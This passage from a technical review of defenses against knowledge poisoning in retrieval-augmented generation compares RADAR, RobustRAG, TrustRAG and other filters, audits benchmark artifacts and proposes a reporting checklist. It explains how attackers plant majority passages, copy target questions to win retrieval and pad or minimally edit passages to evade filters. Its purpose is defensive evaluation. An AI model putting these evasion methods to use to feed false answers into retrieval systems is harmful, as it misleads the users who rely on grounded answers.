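Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, also begin with separate answers and an NLI model, but they use degrees of agreement and contradiction. RADAR chooses which passages to keep by minimizing

E(y) = Σ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|,

where yᵢ is 1 if RADAR keeps passage i and 0 if it removes it. Sᵢ is the cost of removing the passage, which is high if it ranks well and agrees with many others. Fᵢ is the cost of keeping it, which is high if it contradicts passages that agree with many others. Mᵢⱼ measures how much passages i and j agree, so it is costly to keep one and remove the other.

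Chen, Lyu and colleagues prove that a standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the exact minimum. RADAR is not a certified defense, though, because they don't prove that the passages it keeps are genuine, or that its answer is safe when the number of planted passages stays below some limit.

The bridge question shows the difference. Assume that the NLI model's scores are perfect. With one planted passage and four that give 1931, keeping the four and removing the planted one gives RADAR's objective its lowest possible value, zero. With six planted passages and four genuine ones, keeping the six and removing the four also gives zero. RADAR solves both problems exactly, but in the second it keeps the planted passages and gets the answer wrong.

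With ten passages and one planted instruction at the top, the attack success rate (ASR) against RADAR was 11% on RealtimeQA and 32% on TriviaQA. The ASR on RealtimeQA rose to 30% with planted instructions in the top two places. The only adaptive test reused the ambiguous answers that Shen and colleagues had designed for ReliabilityRAG. It changed the ASR by at most three percentage points, but this is little evidence of how well RADAR would resist an attack designed for it.

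RADAR can also store its previous answer to a question and use it as an additional passage. On questions whose answers change from year to year, this raised clean accuracy from 54% to 74%. But it can preserve an outdated answer. In one failure that Chen, Lyu and colleagues describe, only one retrieved document supported the new answer. After an attack on the top-ranked position, RADAR removed that document and kept the old answer.

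### RAGPart and RAGMask: defenses in the retriever

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) tries to keep planted text from reaching the model at all. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, runs a search with each combination, and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. If only one fragment contains text designed to attract the retriever, averaging dilutes the effect of that text.

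RAGMask hides short stretches of each retrieved document in turn. If hiding a stretch greatly reduces the document's similarity to the question, RAGMask removes that stretch, then reranks the documents.

RAGPart builds on a method for classifiers whose proof holds if an attacker controls fewer than about half of the parts. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds when the system returns several documents by majority vote, because a planted document can appear often without ranking first. Returning only one document would restore the guarantee but make the system much less useful. Their theoretical result shows only that RAGPart does better than joining the fragments as text before embedding them. The evidence for RAGMask is entirely experimental.

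Both defenses reduced the success of four attacks, but an attack counted as successful if the retriever returned a planted document, whatever the model then answered. The attacks added text to randomly chosen, irrelevant documents to get them retrieved. A false passage about the Halden Street Bridge would be relevant in every fragment, so averaging the fragments would do little to keep it from being retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues also trained a language model to write less obvious attacks, but they did not train it with feedback from either defense.

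### How attackers can break the assumptions

The most direct method is to fill most of the retrieved places with planted passages. Jung and colleagues note that PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs both broke RobustRAG's assumption of an honest majority this way, which explains their high success rates against it on HotpotQA. Yet the planted passages for all 100 questions in a trial made up only 0.019% of the collection. A certificate depends on the share of retrieved passages that are planted, which can be far larger than the planted share of the whole collection.

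An attacker can also choose questions that few honest passages answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 31% of the passages retrieved from Google for NQ contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. If only two of ten passages support the answer and the others produce no answer, two planted passages are enough for a tie. This may partly explain why a single planted instruction succeeded so often against RADAR on TriviaQA. An operator can estimate the risk by counting how many retrieved passages support the answer on their own for each question in a sample of real ones.

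Defenses that give more weight to higher-ranked passages give attackers a reason to aim for the top ranks. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and 50 passages, the ASR against ReliabilityRAG was about 22% when the planted passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that decades of work on search engines have made the top ranks hard to reach. But their experiments didn't test this, because they re-sorted Google's results with a model that scores relevance and then inserted the planted text at chosen ranks. In a company's document store, copying the question into a file may be enough to reach the top.

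RobustRAG treats all passages equally when it considers them one at a time, so an attacker gains much less from a high rank. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank and dates because attackers can manipulate both.

### Why no rule can correct a planted majority

Better ways of combining answers cannot remove the need for an honest majority. Choudhary and colleagues state that guaranteeing a correct answer when most passages are planted is impossible without outside information. The bridge question shows why:

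1. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931. Four honest passages give that year, and an attacker plants six that give 1947.
2. Now suppose instead that the bridge opened in 1947. Six honest passages give that year, and an attacker plants four that give 1931.
3. The attacker can write anything, so the ten passages could be word for word the same in both cases.
4. A rule that reads only the passages must then treat both cases alike, so it gives the wrong year in at least one of them.

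A rule that is always right when planted passages are a minority must answer 1947 in the second case, so it is wrong in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of answering 1931 and 1947 add up to at most 100%, so the rule is right at most half the time in one of the cases. The same argument applies to a tie.

Outside information helps if it differs between the two cases. It could come from verified publishers or from a ranking that the attacker can't influence. The model's memory can also help, which is how TrustRAG stayed accurate on HotpotQA when nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. The Attention-Variance Filter also needs an honest majority, and it has no proof even under that condition.

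### What these defenses cost

Estimates of how much RobustRAG reduces clean accuracy vary. Xiang and colleagues found that with the keyword method, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 61% to 64% on RealtimeQA and fell from 57% to 56% on NQ. Shen and colleagues, who used 500 NQ questions and three other models, found that RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. In the same test, the change with ReliabilityRAG ranged from a loss of less than one point to a gain of about four. Different models, questions and scoring rules may explain why the two teams' results for RobustRAG differ. A careless test of a rival's method is an unlikely explanation, because the teams share several members.

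The loss is larger for long answers, which keywords summarize badly. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies, a language-model judge scored them 81 out of 100 without a defense, 61 with RobustRAG and 80 with ReliabilityRAG.

Questions that require combining several passages are a more basic problem. Suppose a user asks how old the engineer was when the Halden Street Bridge opened. One passage gives the engineer's year of birth and another gives the opening year, but neither answers the question alone, so RobustRAG would receive only "I don't know" replies. ReliabilityRAG and RADAR would discard both passages for the same reason.

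RobustRAG can group neighboring passages and answer from each group, but this helps only if the passages needed for an answer fall into the same group. In one test, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss in clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Ten passages make only four such groups, so two planted passages can corrupt half of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting complicated questions into simpler ones as future work. An evaluator should test complicated questions separately, since good results on simple facts would not reveal the problem.

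Answering from each passage separately also takes longer. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. With small models on one GPU and ten passages, ReliabilityRAG raised the time per question from 0.1–0.2 to 0.4–0.6 seconds. RADAR, tested with DeepSeek, took 21 seconds for ten passages and 87 seconds for 50, compared with 2 seconds without a defense. Generating the separate answers took nearly all of that time, so an operator who can do this in parallel should see much shorter delays.

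## Checking the benchmark and reporting the result

A defense can also get good results because the planted passages in the test were easy to recognize. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, followed by a full stop, at the front of every planted passage. Honest passages rarely contain the question word for word, so a filter can catch nearly all the planted ones without examining the false claim. Kumar and Sahaym argue that many published detection results reflect such clues, and they offer two ways to check for them.

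### Two checks that need no defense

The first check, containment, is the share of planted passages that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The second, length overlap, is the share of planted passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the honest passages. An evaluator can compute both before running any filter.

Suppose an evaluator has five planted passages for the bridge question, and the middle 90% of honest passages run from 40 to 180 words. If all five planted passages begin with the full question, containment is 100%. If two of them have fewer than 40 words and the other three fall within the range, length overlap is 60%.

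Kumar and Sahaym conclude that near-perfect detection is not evidence of any wider ability if every planted passage contains the question, or if the planted passages' lengths fall outside the range of the honest ones. To show how much these clues help, they built two trivial detectors, one that only looks for the question and one that only counts words. On a collection of medical abstracts, both caught every planted passage. The question detector wrongly removed 0.5% of the honest passages, and the word-count detector removed none.

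The first check can also reveal a misunderstanding about what a team tested. PoisonedRAG's downloadable archive stores the passages without the question, which the program adds later. So two teams can both report using PoisonedRAG even though one tested passages with 100% containment and the other tested passages with 0%.

### What 21 published evaluations used

Kumar and Sahaym then looked at how the planted passages were made in 21 published evaluations of defenses. In eight of them, including those of TrustRAG, RAGDefender and SeCon-RAG, the passages verifiably contained the question.

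Five others had a different clue, such as unusual length or repeated text. In the test of the attention-based detector D-SCAN, planted passages had about 119 to 162 words and clean ones had exactly 100. Word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999, while D-SCAN reached 0.83–0.93. D-SCAN may not depend on length, but this test can't rule out that it does.

Two evaluations used passages without the question, and the published material for the remaining six doesn't show whether their passages included it. RAGuard is one of the six because it has no public code.

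Twelve of the 21 defenses were published without a false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. This count is a little strict because it includes TrustRAG, which reports the equivalent information by giving the number of honest passages its filter keeps. The total also depends on how one classifies three evaluations that the survey marks as partial, nominal or not applicable. Even so, for about half of these defenses, a reader cannot tell how many honest passages the filter removed to achieve its result.

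### Deleting the question

The study's cleanest experiment uses the passages that PoisonedRAG's designers wrote for NQ. Kumar and Sahaym ran each filter on them twice, once with the question at the start of each passage and once without it, and changed nothing else. The retriever returned 93% of the shortened passages, compared with 99% of the originals. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

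| Filter | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 100%, 0.5% | 100%, 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1%, 6.5% | 76.3%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0%, 14.9% | 7.0%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5%, 2.5% | 17.2%, 11.7% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's trained filter | 1.5%, 1.0% | 11.8%, 1.4% |
| Detector that only looks for the question | 0%, 2.5% | 88.2%, 2.3% |

With the question in place, the trivial detector in the last row did better than any of the published filters. Deleting the question hurt RAGuard most. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so it had also become worse at ranking planted passages above honest ones. Even with the threshold reset to give 5% false positives, its miss rate rose from 21.6% to 79.6%, so a new threshold would not have fixed the problem.

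TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost much less because they compare passages with each other, and the five passages planted for each question still resemble one another after the question is deleted. That resemblance also comes from how PoisonedRAG generates the passages, and deleting the question doesn't test how much the defenses rely on it.

### An empty context on 84 questions

The table comes from reimplementations, but Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender, unmodified, on the same planted passages. When they gave TrustRAG's first stage the top five passages for each question, it removed 99% of the planted ones. But with the question in front of them, planted passages filled all five places for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84.

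A filter that removes every passage is right when every passage is planted, but this doesn't show that it can tell planted passages from honest ones. Planted passages filled an average of 4.79 of the five retrieval slots, so the 100 questions had only about 21 honest passages in total. TrustRAG removed about two of these. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0 to 29%, too wide to be useful.

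When the planted passages did not begin with the question, an average of 2.40 of them reached the top five. TrustRAG removed 85% of those and RAGDefender removed 60%. An attacker who leaves the question out therefore gets fewer passages retrieved from a large collection, but the filters remove a smaller share of them.

### Changing the length, with a placebo

Kumar and Sahaym padded short planted passages with honest text until their lengths were typical of the collection, to remove the length clue. The effect on their own filter depended heavily on the subject. On medical texts, padding raised the filter's miss rate by 98 percentage points, and deleting the question raised it by 1. On financial texts, padding raised it by 1 point, and deleting the question raised it by 42. An evaluator who tried only one of these changes would have missed a large weakness on one of the collections.

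Padding adds content as well as length, so the study includes a placebo filler with the same length and vocabulary but with its words in random order. If a filter fails with both kinds of filler, meaningful content can't be the cause.

TrustRAG's first stage missed no unpadded medical passages, 78% of those padded with real sentences, and 83% of those padded with shuffled words. The padding evidently didn't need to be coherent, probably because each passage received different filler and the passages no longer looked like a group. Perplexity and RAGuard failed only with real sentences, because of the averaging effect. Kumar and Sahaym had made the perplexity result the main finding of an earlier draft, as evidence of a length clue, but withdrew it when the placebo produced a different result.

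### When the ranking survives and the decision fails

AUROC measures only how a filter orders passages, and an attack can ruin the threshold while leaving the order mostly intact.

Suppose a filter for the bridge system removes every passage that scores at least 0.5. In the original test, planted passages score above 0.9 and honest ones below 0.1. An attacker then pads the planted passages, which lowers their scores to between 0.2 and 0.3. Every planted passage still scores higher than every honest one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But the filter now removes nothing, so its miss rate is 100%.

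The trained filter that Kumar and Sahaym built failed in much the same way. On medical passages padded with shuffled words, its AUROC was 0.953, which on its own would suggest a good detector, but at the threshold in use the filter missed 98.6% of the planted passages. A threshold that allowed 5% false positives would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%.

Their analysis of the filter's inputs suggests that it had learned that short medical passages were usually planted, so it classified padded passages as probably not planted. When they retrained it without document length as an input, the miss rate fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. A different kind of model, trained on the same inputs including length, missed none of these passages. The failure is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in this particular filter than in trained filters in general.

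Repairing the threshold is harder in practice because an operator doesn't know in advance which padding an attacker will use. One method sets the threshold using only the scores of honest passages. On medical passages padded with real sentences, this reduced the miss rate from 98% to 75% and added about 1.5 percentage points of false positives. When the researchers removed both clues, the AUROC fell to 0.503, no better than guessing, and no threshold could have helped.

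### An evasion has to be retrieved

That last experiment also shows how a miss rate can overstate an attack. With both clues removed from the medical passages, the filter's miss rate was 100%. But the retriever returned only 18% of the edited passages for their target questions. The rest never reached the filter, so only 18% of the planted passages got into the model's context.

In a better attack, Kumar and Sahaym took real passages from the collection, changed only the fact they wanted to falsify, and matched the usual length. On medical texts, the retriever returned 96% of these passages and the filter missed all of them. On NQ, the retriever returned 86% and the filter missed 95% of those, so about 82% reached the model. An evaluator who saw only the first attack might have concluded that an attacker who evades the filter always loses most of the retrievals.

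### How far the study can be trusted

The experiments are small. The collections have 21,000 to 34,000 passages, compared with millions in most tests of PoisonedRAG, and planted passages are easier to retrieve from a small collection. Each result comes from 40 questions and one retriever. The researchers generated the planted passages themselves from published recipes in 15 of the 16 combinations of collection and attack, all except NQ with PoisonedRAG.

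Seven of the published defenses are reimplementations, and only TrustRAG and RAGDefender were also run as released. Kumar and Sahaym describe an error in their own version of another detector, DRS, which looks for unusual directions in a passage's embedding. In an earlier draft, they reported a near-zero miss rate on medical texts, but they had fitted the detector to too few examples, and it missed so little because it removed 94.5% of the honest passages. Anyone who saw that false-positive rate would have noticed the problem. The corrected version has a miss rate of 70% and removes 3.5% of the honest passages.

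The two checks are also better at identifying an easy benchmark than at predicting which defense will fail on it. They predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defense. A set of planted passages can pass both checks and still contain another clue. The best-supported findings are the effect of deleting the question from the original NQ passages and the empty contexts that the released TrustRAG code produced.

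### Rare attacks and false alarms

A filter can have low miss and false-positive rates and still be impractical, because planted passages are rare. If 1% of a 10,000-passage collection is planted, a filter with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 95 planted passages and 495 clean ones.

| | Passages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

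The filter catches 95 planted passages and raises 495 false alarms, so only 95 of 590 flagged passages, or 16%, are planted. In general, if π is the planted share, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged passages that are planted = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flagged passages to be planted, and to about 0.1% for 90% of them to be planted.

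A benchmark often hides this problem. If half of the 10,000 passages were planted, the same filter would catch 4,750 of them and raise 250 false alarms, so 95% of its flags would be correct. In Kumar and Sahaym's collections, planted passages made up 1.5–2.3% of the text but between 9% and 75% of what the retriever returned, because the attacker had targeted every test question.

Most questions that users ask are not targets. If attackers target one question in 1,000 and plant five of the ten passages retrieved for it, then 1,000 questions will return 10,000 passages, of which five are planted. The filter will probably catch at least four of the five, but it will also wrongly flag about 500 legitimate passages. If its errors were independent, it would remove at least one legitimate passage from 40% of the ten-passage sets that contain no planted passages.

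How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged passage. If the bridge system silently drops one of four passages that give 1931, the answer will probably still be right. If only one passage has the answer, the system loses it for 5% of such questions. If a person has to review every flag, 500 false alarms for five real attacks may be too many for anyone to keep reading.

An operator can choose the threshold by comparing these costs. If letting a planted passage through is ρ times as bad as removing an honest one, and p is the probability that a passage is planted, then removing it does less expected harm when pρ > 1 − p, or

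p > 1/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 20, the filter should remove any passage with more than about a 5% chance of being planted. This rule works only if the filter's scores are accurate probabilities for the passages it will screen. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their filter on sets in which 34% of the passages were planted. If only 1% were actually planted, a passage that the filter scored at 50% would have only about a 2% chance of being planted.

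An easy benchmark can't test the choice of threshold rule. In 12 of 26 test conditions, three different threshold rules made the same decision about every passage. The rules matched by design in two of these conditions, and in most of the others the scores were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold made no difference.

### Thirteen attacks against seven defenses

The broadest comparison of defenses is the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Seven of its 13 attacks are meant to produce a chosen false answer. Three are meant to make the system reply "I don't know" to particular questions, and three to make it do so whenever a question contains a trigger phrase. The seven defenses include two not covered in earlier sections. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer, and the norm filter checks for embeddings of unusual length.

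The table gives results on NQ for four of the attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Each cell gives the ASR, then the accuracy under attack.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG, rewritten form | Text that induces refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 27% | 94%, 2% | 88%, 4% | 87%, 13% |
| Paraphrased question | 62%, 25% | 93%, 1% | 83%, 4% | 97%, 2% |
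| Perplexity filter | 60%, 27% | 94%, 3% | 89%, 4% | 88%, 12% |
| Norm filter | 61%, 27% | 94%, 3% | 89%, 4% | 87%, 12% |
| InstructRAG | 57%, 39% | 41%, 54% | 62%, 37% | 0%, 78% |
| Astute RAG | 58%, 39% | 42%, 42% | 69%, 23% | 1%, 73% |
| RobustRAG | 31%, 43% | 28%, 39% | 26%, 46% | 11%, 78% |
| TrustRAG | 5%, 68% | 3%, 72% | 4%, 70% | 1%, 74% |

The test conditions favor TrustRAG, which looks like the clear winner. In all four columns, most of the five retrieved passages were planted. This gives TrustRAG's cluster filter a large group to find and violates RobustRAG's assumption that most passages are clean. None of the attackers adapted to a defense, and the targeted passages include the question.

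Zhang and colleagues' expanded collections, which add five (medium) or 30 (large) correct passages per question, show TrustRAG's drawbacks. Under the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, TrustRAG's false-positive rate was 3% on the original NQ and 94% on the medium version. On the large version, the attack success rate was 3% with or without TrustRAG, but accuracy was 73% with it and 89% without it. Reporting only attack success rates would hide this loss of accuracy.

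The 94% is not a fair estimate for an ordinary collection, because the extra honest passages come from one model and all begin with the target question, the same features that make PoisonedRAG's passages easy to spot. The figure does show that the filter responds to how a set of passages was produced, not to whether they are true. In a test on the original NQ where essentially none of the attack's passages were retrieved, TrustRAG removed 26% of the honest passages.

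Detection accuracy, the share of all passages that a filter classifies correctly, is another common measure that can mislead. The perplexity filter scored 100% against Phantom, the same failed attack, and 4% against PoisonedRAG, although it flagged essentially nothing in either test. The Phantom test had no malicious passages to catch. In the PoisonedRAG test, only about 4% of the retrieved passages were honest, and the filter classified only those correctly.

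Phantom also shows how a defense can make an attack appear to succeed. The attack's target answer is "I don't know". It never succeeded on NQ without a defense, but the measured ASR was 30% when the system paraphrased questions and 14% with RobustRAG. Those systems declined to answer more often, and the scoring rule counted their refusals as successful attacks.

### Answers prevented and answers introduced

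Dahal and Xiong designed a protocol that separates such effects. For every question, the evaluator saves four answers: with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with the defense off and on. Everything else stays fixed. Two counts then describe what the defense did under attack:

- Prevented (P) is the share of questions where the attacker's answer appears without the defense and disappears with it.
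- Introduced (J) is the share where the attacker's answer appears only with the defense.

The change in ASR is P − J, so comparing two attack success rates shows only the net effect. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the ASR was 60% both with and without TrustRAG, although the defense had prevented 20 of the attacker's answers in 100 questions and introduced 20 others.

Those counts include any reply that contains the target answer as a success. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of replies in which the result had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where TrustRAG appeared to prevent a successful attack, but only six of the 20 where it appeared to introduce one. In the other 14, TrustRAG's reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

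They then had a language model judge whether each reply endorsed the target answer. The table compares the two scoring rules when each question has one planted passage. Each cell gives the number of replies out of 100 that contained the target, then the number that endorsed it.

| Defense | HotpotQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 35 | 64, 42 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60, 34 | 42, 20 |
| Prompt that urges caution | 72, 61 | 70, 55 |
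| TrustRAG | 60, 11 | 46, 7 |

The choice of rule changes the ranking. On NQ, RobustRAG is slightly ahead of TrustRAG when any mention counts, but well behind when only endorsements count. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence worsened results under both rules.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was uncertain about 26 replies in a sample of 95, and human readers agreed with it on 64 of the other 69. It also could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 replies to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, partly because TrustRAG's replies are long. TrustRAG clearly reduced endorsements in this test, but the test does not show whether its answers remained useful. They may not have, since Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG's accuracy under attack was often more than 20 percentage points below that of an undefended system without an attack.

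A summary number can also improve because a defense damages clean answers. Let r be the rate of target answers, with subscripts for clean (c) or poisoned (p) retrieval and for the defense off (0) or on (1). One could measure protection by how much the defense shrinks the extra target answers that poisoning causes:

Γ = (r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1).

For TrustRAG on HotpotQA, this is (60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 12 points. The rate under attack stayed at 60%. The entire gain comes from the share of clean replies that mention the target rising from 17% to 29%, so it does not show protection.

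### How many passages and how many questions

Which defense looks good can depend on how many passages the attacker plants. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that raises an alarm when one passage's retrieval score stands out from the rest. With a threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when the attacker planted one passage. With five planted passages it caught none of 96, because all five retrieved passages were then similar and no score stood out. Cluster filters, in contrast, do worse when the attacker plants only one passage.

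One planted passage was also usually enough to change the answer. In tests with five planted passages, at least one of them produced the target answer on its own in all 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA and in 91 of 92 on NQ. The standard setting of five therefore includes a lot of repetition, which helps some defenses and which an attacker could often omit.

Most of these studies use 100 questions or fewer, which leaves wide margins of error. In the HotpotQA test with one planted passage, TrustRAG had a net effect of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −12 to +13 percentage points. If no attack succeeds on 100 questions, the true ASR could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 7% with 40 questions.

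Software errors can affect results more than chance does. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's testing program saved only the first line of each RobustRAG reply. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the target answer appeared in 23 of 100 first lines but in 60 of the full replies. With five planted passages, the figures were 26 and 91. They found the error and corrected the counts without rerunning the model, because the program had also kept the raw output.

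### A reporting checklist

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules for filters, and the protocol of Dahal and Xiong adds a way to record answers. The following list combines them with the other problems described in this section. A report on a RAG defense should give:

1. The claim under test, the attacker's access and budget, and whether the attacker adapted to this defense.
2. Containment and length overlap for the passages as the attack inserts them, along with the length range of the honest passages.
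3. The scores of detectors that only look for the question or only count words, so that readers can see what the filter adds.
4. Results after removing each clue separately and then together, including changes that made no difference. Any test that adds text should have a shuffled placebo.
5. The miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, how the operator chose that threshold, and the number of honest passages behind each rate. AUROC belongs beside these figures, and comparisons between filters should use the same false-positive rate.
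6. The share of ordinary questions for which the filter removes an honest passage, and the share for which it removes every passage.
7. The expected number of false alarms for each real detection, at a realistic rate of attack.
8. For every claimed evasion, whether the retriever still returned the passage and whether the false claim was intact.
9. The answers prevented and introduced under attack, and clean accuracy with and without the defense, including on questions that the model can't answer from memory.
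10. The scoring rule, the number of uncertain judgments, and how often human readers agreed with an automatic judge.
11. Results with one planted passage and then with more, the number of questions, and confidence intervals.
12. The code version of the defense, whether it is the designers' own or a reimplementation, and the raw replies, so that others can score them again.

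## Deciding how far to rely on a grounded answer

Test results show how often a defense stops an attack. Someone who asks when the Halden Street Bridge opened needs to know whether to believe one particular answer. That depends on three questions:

1. Does the answer follow from the retrieved documents?
2. Are the documents honest, meaning that nobody planted them to mislead?
3. Are the documents true?

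A grounded answer meets only the first condition. The table shows how the three can come apart for the bridge, which opened in 1931.

| Answer and citation | Follows from the document | Honest document | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, citing a city archive page that gives 1931 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1947, citing a planted passage that gives 1947 | Yes | No | No |
| 1913, citing a guidebook that misprinted the year | Yes | Yes | No |
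| 1931, citing a page that covers only the repairs | No | Yes | Yes |

A program that compares answers with their citations would approve the second and third answers and reject the last one, although the last one is right.

Even the first condition often fails. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) cites audits in which fluent answers often carried citations that didn't support them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes models that took concerns quoted in a news article and presented them as plain statements. Similarly, "a resident recalls that the bridge opened in 1947" could become "the bridge opened in 1947".

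The tone of an answer doesn't help much in deciding whether to rely on it either. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) planted false values in a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

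### Can a filter guarantee that a passage is true?

*RAGSentinel* (2026) gives a short version of the pessimistic view: a defense that reads only the surface of a text works in the space that the attacker controls. The full argument has four steps:

1. Filters read a passage's text, its similarity to other passages, its agreement with them, or the model's reaction to it.
2. A false passage can match a true one on all of these.
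3. Attackers can find such passages affordably.
4. No such filter can therefore guarantee that the passages it keeps are true.

The first premise describes the published filters well, although some also use the model's memory, which an attacker can't edit.

The second premise is strongest for text and similarity. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of RAGShield in which changing one number in a document left its embedding almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. Changing 1931 to 1947 would probably have as little effect. The premise holds for agreement only when honest evidence is scarce or the attacker plants a majority, because the attacker can't rewrite the honest passages. The premise is least certain for the model's reaction, which the attacker controls only indirectly.

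The conclusion follows without the third premise. One false passage that gets through the filter disproves a guarantee, however much effort it took to find. The effort required affects how often attacks will succeed, so a filter that guarantees nothing may still lower the risk a great deal.

### Why real attacks may be harder

One argument against the pessimistic view is that influence may leave traces inside the model, and hiding them can take hours of computing. *SilentRetrieval* also found that having to evade a reranker increased its optimizer's running time from about 15 minutes per document to between 42 and 51 minutes.

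But some evasions take almost no effort. TriShieldRAG, a defense by Mohanty and colleagues, screens documents before they enter the collection. The attacker left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title. All 500 planted documents then passed the screening, even though the attacker used no optimization and had no access to the retriever.

Competition for retrieval is a better objection. On the open web, as *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) explains, a page has to rank highly in a search engine before an AI system will read it. In a fixed collection, adding more passages also weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When *SilentRetrieval*'s collection grew 210-fold, from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of planted documents in the top ten fell from 86% to 74%, and the attack success rate fell from 60%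 to 42%, a relative drop of less than a third.

Attackers may also reduce each other's success. *PoisonArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attack methods competing on the same questions, each promoting a different false answer. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 84% of the time alone but 12% in competition, and the black-box version fell from 74% to 8%. GASLITE, which optimizes text to rank highly, fell less, from 87% to 58%.

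Most attackers do poorly in these results, but users may still get many false answers. If four attackers each win on a different 20% of questions, the system answers 80% of questions falsely. A single attacker's ASR doesn't measure this total, so a test with rival attackers should also report how often the system gives the true answer.

The last objection is that many real attackers will never study the defense. This is plausible and is a good reason to keep a lightweight filter that stops known attacks. However, an attacker can evade a filter by accident. Someone who writes an ordinary false article about the bridge has no reason to put the user's exact question at the top, so a filter that depends on finding the question will miss the article.

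### Combining defenses

Combining defenses helps most when they fail for different reasons. *SilentRetrieval* tested combinations of voting over separate answers with two retrieval defenses (a reranker and added keyword search). The tests used one planted document per question and a small model, Llama-2-7B.

| Defense | ASR | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Keyword search and reranker | 41.5% | Not reported as a multiple |
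| Voting, 5 passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Both, 5 passages | 25.6% | 6× |
| Both, 10 passages | 21.3% | 11× |

With five passages, the expected attack success rate (ASR) would be 57.5% × (41.5/57.5) × (38.2/57.5), or about 28%, if the two kinds of defense worked independently. The measured ASR of 25.6% is close to that, which suggests that each kind caught attacks the other missed.

An adaptive attack optimized for the keyword search and the reranker raised the attack success rate from 41.5% to 44.1% when both defenses were used, and from 46.8% to 51.2% when only the reranker was used. These gains are modest, but the attack didn't adapt to voting, so the 25.6% and 21.3% success rates with voting are results for static attacks.

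TriShieldRAG shows how a combination of defenses can fail. It screens documents, reranks the retrieved passages by their estimated trustworthiness, then asks models from three companies for an answer. Against ordinary PoisonedRAG on NQ, the ASR fell from 79% to 1%, but the screening accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Once the attacker got past the screening, the ASR was 62% with the defense and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%.

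The later stages failed together because they relied on the same passages. When planted passages agreed with each other, the system trusted them more than honest passages, and it sometimes discarded the honest ones before the three models voted. Agreement among the models does not corroborate an answer if they all read the same false documents. When all five passages were planted, the models' average agreement was 0.96, and 99% of the answers were the attacker's.

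Other combinations do better. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who paraphrased planted text to evade their filter for structural clues. Adding a consistency check by a language model cut the ASR on NQ from 32% to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The attacker adapted only to the structural filter, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who also adapts to the consistency check.

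### What other measures assume

An operator can also use measures that don't require recognizing a bad passage. Each needs something else to be true.

| Measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Control over who can add documents | The controls cover every route into the collection, and the people with access are honest and careful |
| Authenticated sources | The publisher knows the subject, and nobody else can publish under its name |
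| Independent corroboration | The sources established the fact separately, and the attacker doesn't control enough of them |
| Abstention | The system can recognize weak evidence, and the user has another way to find the answer |
| Limits on actions | A person or a reliable check can stop an error before it does serious harm |

Researchers have paid much less attention to controlling sources than to attacking them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers 64 papers mainly about attacks, but only four works mainly about deciding which documents to admit, tracking their origin or tracing bad answers to their source.

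One of those four attaches cryptographic proof of origin to the evidence behind an answer. A valid signature on the city archive's announcement would show that the archive published it and that nobody has changed it since, but the archive could still have the year wrong.

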